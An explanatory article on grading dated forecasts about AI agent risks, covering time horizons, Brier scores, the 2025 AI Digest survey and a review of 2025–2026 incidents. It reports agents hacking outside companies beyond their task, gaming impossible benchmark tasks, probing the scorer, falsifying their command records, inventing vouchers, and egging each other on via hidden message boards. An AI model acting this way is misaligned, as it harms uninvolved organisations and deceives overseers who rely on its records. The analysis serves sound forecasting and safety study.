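# How Well Dated Near-Term Predictions About AI Agent Risks Have Held Up

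## What a dated prediction is and how it is scored

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. It consists of a language model and a surrounding program, called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to the tools and feeds the results back. This loop repeats until the agent finishes or its budget runs out. Since 2021, forecasters, AI companies, governments and critics have predicted what agents would be able to do, how they would misbehave and what harm would follow, often by a given date. Many of those dates have now passed, so readers can compare the predictions with what happened. A fair comparison takes some care because many of the predictions were loosely worded and a handful of right or wrong answers can easily be luck.

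### Claims that someone can check

A dated prediction is a claim about a checkable event or quantity, with a deadline by which someone can judge it. Forecasters use "resolution" to mean deciding, by stated criteria, whether the predicted event happened. "Agents will be a serious security problem by 2026" has a date but no criteria, so two honest readers could resolve it in opposite ways. "By 31 December 2026 an AI company will confirm that one of its agents entered another firm's computers without permission" is much better, but someone still has to decide whether a break-in during a safety test counts. Careful question writers settle such cases in advance.

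Predictions about agents make four kinds of claim (the examples are invented):

- A capability claim concerns what agents will be able to do. "By the end of 2027 an agent will build a working web browser from a one-page description."
- A misbehaviour claim has agents acting against the intentions of their developers or users. "Before 2028 a company will report that an agent copied itself to computers outside its control", which researchers call self-exfiltration.
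- A harm claim is about damage in the world, such as money lost or services disrupted. "An attack run mostly by agents will cost one firm over $100 million by mid-2027."
- A response claim is about how companies, governments or the public will react. "A national government will order a company to withdraw an agent before 2028."

The same incident can prove some of these claims right and others wrong. Suppose an agent breaks into a stranger's server during a test, takes nothing, and the owner learns of it from the developer's apology. Predictions that agents could do this and that one would do it were both right, but a prediction of serious damage was not. Anyone with access to a model can test a capability claim. A misbehaviour claim resolves "yes" only if somebody notices the incident and discloses it, so a "no" could also mean that an incident went unnoticed or undisclosed. Scoring a harm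 claim also requires deciding how much of the damage the agent caused.

### The task time horizon

Many capability claims use one particular unit, the task time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The unit comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human professionals on most of 170 tasks. The shortest took seconds (picking the shell script out of four file names), while others took eight hours or more. Agents then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

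probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

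A time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent can work unattended; agents usually finish much faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A prediction that leaves out the success rate is hard to resolve, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The tasks are also mostly in software. A January 2026 METR note on the limits of the measure reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking.

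The same note put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval is very wide for a number that may decide whether a forecast was right. The problem has grown as models have improved, because there are few very long tasks and few humans have completed them while being timed. In May 2026 METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. That update used a new set of longer tasks, for which the human times are mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

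The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So "the horizon will double every six months" is easier to judge than "the horizon will pass 30 hours". Even equal multiples are not equal gains, however. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

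### The Brier score

Once a set of predictions has resolved, the usual way to grade the probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote at the US Weather Bureau after what he described as more than half a century of controversy over how to verify forecasts. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

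Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version gives exactly double these numbers for yes-or-no events, which is worth checking before comparing scores from different places.)

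A hypothetical forecaster gave four events chances of 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The event at 10% did not happen, and the other three did.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 30% | yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| 60% | yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 80% | yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |

The gaps sum to 0.70, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.175. This is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Most of the penalty comes from the 30% forecast.

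Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 10% to look bold, and 0.30 by saying 0%. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

A single number still combines two skills. The first is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about one in five of the events a forecaster calls 20% likely should happen. The second is discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and five happen. Ana gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Carla gives 60% to the five that happen and 40%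 to the five that don't.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination plus b(1 − b), where b is the share of all events that happened (here a half, giving 0.25). Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency that followed it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b. Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless. Ben and Carla have the same Brier score, but only Ben's probabilities can be used as stated. Carla's forecasts perfectly separate the events that happened from those that didn't, but her probabilities are far too close to 50%, so anyone who knew her record could correct them by moving them towards 0 and 100%.

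The score works poorly for rare events, which are what the most worrying predictions are about. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 5% scores 0.0025. Both scores are nearly perfect, and a year without a disaster is almost no evidence about which forecaster was right. Yet a fivefold difference in the chance of a disaster could change what a government ought to do.

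### Forecasts of dates and quantities

When a prediction is about a quantity, a forecaster can give a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and two quartiles, with a 25% chance that the true value falls below the lower one and a 25% chance that it falls above the upper one. Over many such forecasts, half of the true values should fall between the quartiles. If far more than half fall outside, the forecaster was overconfident. If most of those outside are above the upper quartile, the forecasts tended to be too low, and if most are below the lower quartile, they tended to be too high.

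*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, January 2026) forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40, so the range from 15 to 40 should contain the true value 60% of the time. This forecast can be scored as three yes-or-no forecasts, with an 80% chance of passing 15 hours, 50% of passing 24 and 20% of passing 40. The Brier formula applies to these as before. A final value of 30 hours would give squared gaps of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, for an average of 0.11. A value of 100 hours would give 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, for an average of 0.31.

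Within weeks METR measured a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in March that the forecast already looked much too conservative. The confidence interval on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, extending past both ends of Cotra's range, so the forecast would be hard to grade strictly even with a perfect scoring rule.

Forecasts about dates are scored the same way, but one forecast can contain several predictions that resolve at different times. Suppose somebody gives an event a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2033. Readers will tend to remember this as "she predicted 2028". If the event has not happened by the end of 2026, only the first prediction has resolved. Its squared gap is 0.0625, which is a fairly good score, but it is too early to call the whole forecast a miss or a success.

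### Small samples and shared luck

If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, one will happen on average. The chance that none happens is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and the chance that exactly one happens is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, about 39%. That leaves about 26% for two or more. So about one time in four, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see events happen at double the stated rate or more, and critics will call the forecaster complacent. If the true chance of each event were instead 20%, there would still be a 38% chance that no more than one happened, and the 10% forecasts would look accurate even though they were too low.

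The problem is worse for forecasts about agents, because their outcomes are not independent. A new generation of models tends to get better at coding, finding security flaws and completing long tasks at roughly the same time, which changes the odds of every prediction that depends on those skills. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a fast year, in which each of the ten events has a 40% chance of happening, and that in an ordinary year each has a 2.5% chance. Each event still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of four or more happening is about 12%, compared with about 1.3% if the events were independent.

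Twenty resolved questions about a single year amount to far fewer than twenty tests of a forecaster, because someone who always expects fast progress, or always expects delay, will look skilled in a year that happens to fit that expectation. Agreement among forecasters who read the same sources is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated.

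### How a record can mislead

Vague wording is the oldest problem in scoring predictions. Sarma and colleagues describe most past predictions about AI timelines as informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking. They cite a 2015 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 such predictions, which found no distinguishable difference between experts' forecasts and those of non-experts. They add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, fuzzy ones. When nobody keeps a list of predictions, people remember the ones that came true. A commentator who made thirty predictions and now quotes the four that came true has not shown any forecasting skill, and readers usually can't find the other twenty-six.

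The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids that problem by publishing a verdict on every prediction it has made. Of 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The forecasters grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion. That advice is sound because the score can depend heavily on how partials are counted. Of the ten forecasts made in 2025, two were hits, five partials and three misses, which gives a score of 20% if partials count for nothing and 45% if they count for half.

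The forecasts also don't include probabilities. A 48% rate of full hits would be excellent for a forecaster who had given each event a 20% chance, but very poor for one who had given each a 90% chance. Without probabilities, nobody can compute calibration. The hit rate alone mostly reflects how daring the predictions were, since anyone can reach 100% by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

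The authors also believe they are better at predicting what technologists will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. They may be right, and that would matter for response claims. But the 38% score for geopolitics rests on four predictions, and the six predictions they class as policy scored 67%, slightly above the 63% for research.

Several of their misses were right in direction but too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A fair grader still counts this as a miss, because without a deadline a prediction could never be scored as wrong. It also helps to record whether a miss was early or baseless, since the difference matters to anyone deciding how much to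 prepare.

The last trap is that a forecast can change what it forecasts, and this has no clean fix. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the growth of computer chips that helped make itself true by becoming a target for the whole industry. A warning can instead prevent the event it predicts. If a company reads that agents will soon break out of their test environments and tightens those environments in response, the forecast may be scored as wrong because it was useful. But any forecaster whose predicted disaster didn't happen can claim this. The claim deserves credit only if the forecaster can point to a particular measure, adopted before the deadline and because of the warning, that would plausibly have stopped the event. A forecaster can do better by stating the conditions at the start, as in "30% if companies keep their present safeguards, 10% if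 they adopt outside audits". The grader then scores the branch whose condition was met, and the other is never tested.

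## What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026 there were more than a dozen public cases of AI agents attacking or meddling with real computer systems. In a few, spies or criminals directed the agent. In most, a developer or a government laboratory was testing or training the agent, and it went further than anyone had asked. Many predictions were unclear about whether these test and training cases would count. To judge those predictions fairly, a grader needs to know whether the agent was in a test or in ordinary use, whether its safeguards were on, and whether anyone had told it that its surroundings were simulated.

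"Safeguards" here mostly means classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and actions. Companies routinely turn them off for cybersecurity tests to see the most a model can do. The model's safety training, which teaches it to avoid harmful actions, usually stays in place.

### Spies, criminals and software flaws

People directed the first widely reported attack in which an agent did most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. It also reported that Claude sometimes claimed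 to have obtained login details that did not work.

The attackers used a publicly available product with its safeguards on, and got around them by telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. So the campaign fulfils a prediction that agents would carry out most of a real attack, but not one that they would attack anyone unprompted. Critics in the security field complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to investigate, so the company is the only source for the 80 to 90% figure.

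By September 2026, ordinary criminals were using AI agents in a similar way. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably after money, who built a set of agents around an AI coding chatbot and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.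 It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

The model was assigned to find flaws, so this is evidence about capability claims, regardless of the model's safeguards or what it believed about its surroundings. The effects so far look mostly good. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points to a large rise in the number of serious flaws disclosed and patched, and suggests that limiting access to the strongest models helped keep the effects mostly good.

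Mythos Preview did misbehave in other tests. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* describes one in which the model got onto the open internet and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own agents had broken in. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and on a more capable research model that the company had never planned to release.

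The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers and given the agents no direct internet access. The agents found a way out anyway. Epoch AI thought this was foreseeable from earlier tests of such models' capabilities.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, for six days without paying them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a makeshift message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The research model accounted for around 95% of the activity.

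Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that none of its models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents worked out a general way to cheat. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn this, whereas OpenAI had first said they were looking for the answers.

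The agents had instructions to use one specified flaw and a warning that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues mention no instruction that the outside world was simulated, and they found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and a few words later added "Yet goal solution."

The known harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later added that its agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, taken full control of one, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They had also entered one account on each of four other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

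OpenAI traced the unauthorised message boards to a training run in May, two months before the break-in, so the misbehaviour was not limited to one hacking test. One of its teams noticed some of this activity later in May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not realise what it meant.

The three outside investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. This is a limitation of their investigation, because they saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

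### Four incidents with Claude

In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and disclosed a fourth incident in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag tests with classifiers off and safety training in place. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access.

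- In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm, and the model went on to enter that firm's database.
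- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had arguably been reasonable to think the systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had changed its view. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

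The new assessment rested partly on reruns, in which the researchers restarted each model from points in the middle of its transcript, edited the evidence it saw and watched whether its behaviour changed. Mythos 5 mostly carried on as the signs that it was on the real internet grew clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was a legitimate target. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

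Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. It found no attempt to hide their actions, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. These incidents fulfil a prediction that agents would break into real companies during tests. A prediction that they would do so *knowingly* fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, since it said that its target was real, but it is much less clear whether it fits Mythos 5.

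### AISI, Meta, Google and Medicare

AISI also had an incident, which its staff discovered on 28 July. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

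On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the hack to a configuration error. Meta did not name the victim, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the company's statement brief and vague. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a full retrospective would follow.

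During tests in May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, which became public in September. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google said the model ended each intrusion when it found that the company was real. Google had learned of the break-ins at the end of July and did not think they required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

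These confirmations are less independent than they look. Statements quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's running list of what he calls accidental cyberattacks (Willison, 2026) show that one testing firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Its OpenAI incident was separate from the Hugging Face one. Someone who predicted break-ins by all four companies' models would have been right four times, but faulty test environments from a shared source contributed to all four incidents.

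In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task reached non-public data on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Because the task was health research, this case is harder to dismiss as a hacking test that got out of its test environment. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that Australian officials were furious that OpenAI took months to tell them. In October, an OpenAI executive apologised to members of parliament and described new monitoring that lets staff stop training when models use the internet in ways they shouldn't. That monitoring applies to training, so this was not ordinary use by a customer either.

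Willison's list includes several smaller cases. OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. They also used public wikis to pass each other thousands of messages. Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, and the department processed none of them.

| Case | Happened | Disclosed | Setting | Classifiers | Told it was a simulation? |
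|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign | Sept 2025 | Nov 2025 | ordinary use, by attackers | on | no, but misled about the purpose |
| Claude, four incidents | Jan to July 2026 | July and Sept 2026 | test | off | yes |
| Gemini | May 2026 | Sept 2026 | test | unclear | unclear |
| Medicare | June 2026 | Sept 2026 | research task, apparently in training | unclear | unclear |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | test | off | none reported |
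| AISI | July 2026 | Aug 2026 | test, internet allowed | off | unclear |
| Meta | unclear | Aug 2026 | test | unclear | unclear |

The gap between the second and third columns can change how a prediction is scored. Suppose a question had asked whether any AI company would confirm by 30 June 2026 that its agent had broken into an outside organisation without being asked to. It would have resolved "no", although Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agents had all carried out such break-ins by then.

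### Was it loss of control?

Journalists called the Hugging Face agents "rogue", but experts disagreed about whether the word was accurate. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

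An Astral Codex Ten post argued that an AI "only doing what it was told", with results nobody wanted, is what people who worry about misalignment had been describing all along. The post also lists mitigating factors, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI may have built the test environment badly. It borrows policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control.

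This is mostly a disagreement about words. Nobody quoted here disputes that the agents did something OpenAI didn't want, and that is enough to fulfil a prediction of misbehaviour. A prediction of rogue AI in Hammond's sense would require a model to permanently escape OpenAI's servers, and nobody quoted here says that happened.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has tried to grade such events on a scale from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental breakdown of the mechanisms of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the OpenAI, AISI and first three Claude incidents at Level 2. That level requires incidents to move from test environments into production, and several pieces of evidence to point to the same warning sign. The sign IST found was that agents had acquired access and resources that nobody had authorised.

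The second condition seems clearly met. The first is more doubtful, because the victims' systems were in production but the agents were not. IST itself notes that in every case someone had disabled some of the classifiers, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a path to the internet. A sceptic can fairly reply that customers don't use agents under these conditions. The Medicare case, which became public after the grading, slightly weakens that reply.

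Both AISI and OpenAI kept the ability to switch their agents off. AISI shut down all its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI began stopping its agents on 19 July, the day an alert led it to investigate, but the activity had by then gone on for eleven days, and nobody had known there was a reason to stop it.

Predictions about deception held up better than the finding of "no attempt to hide" might suggest, since that finding covers only Anthropic's four incidents. In AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after a member of the public challenged it. The Hugging Face agents developed ways to falsify the record of their own commands, and Wijk and colleagues found small trials of this in about 7% of the transcripts. However, the Hugging Face agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

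### How often agents misbehave

A list of incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the times they had the opportunity but didn't. Controlled tests do give rates, but these depend heavily on the set-up. For example, AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while in Anthropic's replica of the PyPI incident it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic also set tasks that no model could complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running an agent), and Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave it.

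Newer models did better. In the PyPI replica, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. This makes it hard to know how worrying the figure is.

Agents can also pick up misbehaviour from each other. OpenAI found that in July the messages on the board began to change how agents reasoned and behaved. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, had already become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

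Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the Hugging Face attack quickly joined in. Many of these agents had found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample. Still, a rate measured on agents working alone could understate what a large group of them will do.

### What nobody had documented

As of December 2026, some of the most serious predictions had not come true on the public record. No AI had been documented copying itself to computers outside its developer's control and continuing to run there. Anthropic said that Claude had not done this in any of its first three incidents. The Hugging Face agents set up a base on an outside company's computers, but they used it to launch commands and store files, and the published accounts describe no copy of a model running there. The Hugging Face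 case might therefore fulfill a prediction of "persistence on outside systems" but not one of self-exfiltration.

There is no documented case in 2025 or 2026 of an AI agent acting alone and causing mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The harms on record are stolen credentials, exposed or deleted data, and the work of cleaning up. A large theft in which people direct an AI tool would fulfil a prediction about misuse, not one about agents acting alone.

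The record is more reliable for disasters than for self-copying, because mass deaths would be hard to miss, even if investigators took a while to find the cause. An agent's copy of itself running quietly on a rented server would be much easier to overlook. Anthropic tried to contact the victims of its first three incidents and reached two, neither of which had noticed that Claude had been in its systems.

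## A one-year forecast by 421 people

At the end of 2024, people in AI were arguing about whether progress had stalled. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, collected numerical forecasts from 421 people about how things would stand on 31 December 2025. The eleven questions covered five benchmarks, four of OpenAI's risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, every question was optional and answers were private by default, so participants had little reason to answer in a way meant to impress others.

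### Who took part

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that the organisers promoted the survey on Twitter, through their mailing list and among people they knew. A few well-known AI researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, posted their own answers, and some of their followers probably took part. About 73% of participants reported some professional or academic experience in AI, according to an analysis by Epoch AI and the organisers. Four in five of those had five years' experience or less.

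Participants also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half said 2030 or earlier, and 90% said 2040 or earlier. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

The respondents were mostly early in their careers, expected enormous changes soon and worried about them. They don't represent the public, or even AI researchers, but their views make the survey a good test of the common complaint that people who worry about AI exaggerate how fast it is improving.

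Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring rule. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which later published AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because of this role. Most questions could be resolved with little judgement, but one of the risk ratings required a lot.

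### Five benchmarks

The benchmark questions all concerned skills that might help AI systems do AI research:

- RE-Bench, which METR built, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so an excellent answer can score more than 1. The median human expert reached 0.66 in eight hours.
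- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from public Python projects. The AI edits the code, and automatic tests check the result.
- Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest and 25 hours on the hardest.
- OSWorld has about 360 ordinary computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them.
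- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI created it.

Participants could add an 80% range to each forecast. The last column gives the share of those ranges that contained the result.

| Benchmark | Score shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
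| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The forecasters expected very large benchmark gains in a single year, and those gains occurred. Four of the five median forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly, so this worried group did not exaggerate, at least on benchmarks.

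The ranges also look well calibrated. On average, 81% of them contained the result. But fewer than half of the participants gave usable ranges, and because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, this is closer to five tests of calibration than to several hundred.

Some of the close matches were also partly luck, most clearly the one on FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. About a third of the people on the leaderboard had already answered, and o3 beat their median forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began. The median of those who answered later was somewhat too high. The 40% comes from pooling the two groups.

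The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested, which would mean the forecast was too low. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. The organisers later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error to nearly 13 percentage points.

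SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Forecasters argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the midpoint of the scale. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was slightly puzzled that they failed. The forecast seems to have been demanding, since all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems. A single model would have had to solve more than all of them combined to reach 88%.

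### Why the hacking forecast missed

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Claude Opus 4.5 got the top score by solving 32 of 39 tasks (Anthropic left out one of the 40), as Cotra noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Part of the forecasting error came from the survey itself. The organisers told participants that the best score so far was 35%. They didn't know that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the figure participants were given. If they had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, the forecast would have been 72% and the error half as large.

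The rest seems to come from the forecasters' reasoning, though only a few dozen of them explained their answers. Some said that the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate the trend in scores. The question was about the best *reported* score, so forecasts depended on both what models could do and what companies would disclose. Many participants lowered their forecasts because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing a high hacking score that would bring scrutiny, but that prediction was wrong.

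The median forecast was too low for hacking, which matters most of the five skills to the incidents of 2026. A security team that had planned around that forecast would have expected agents at the end of 2025 to be noticeably weaker at hacking than they were.

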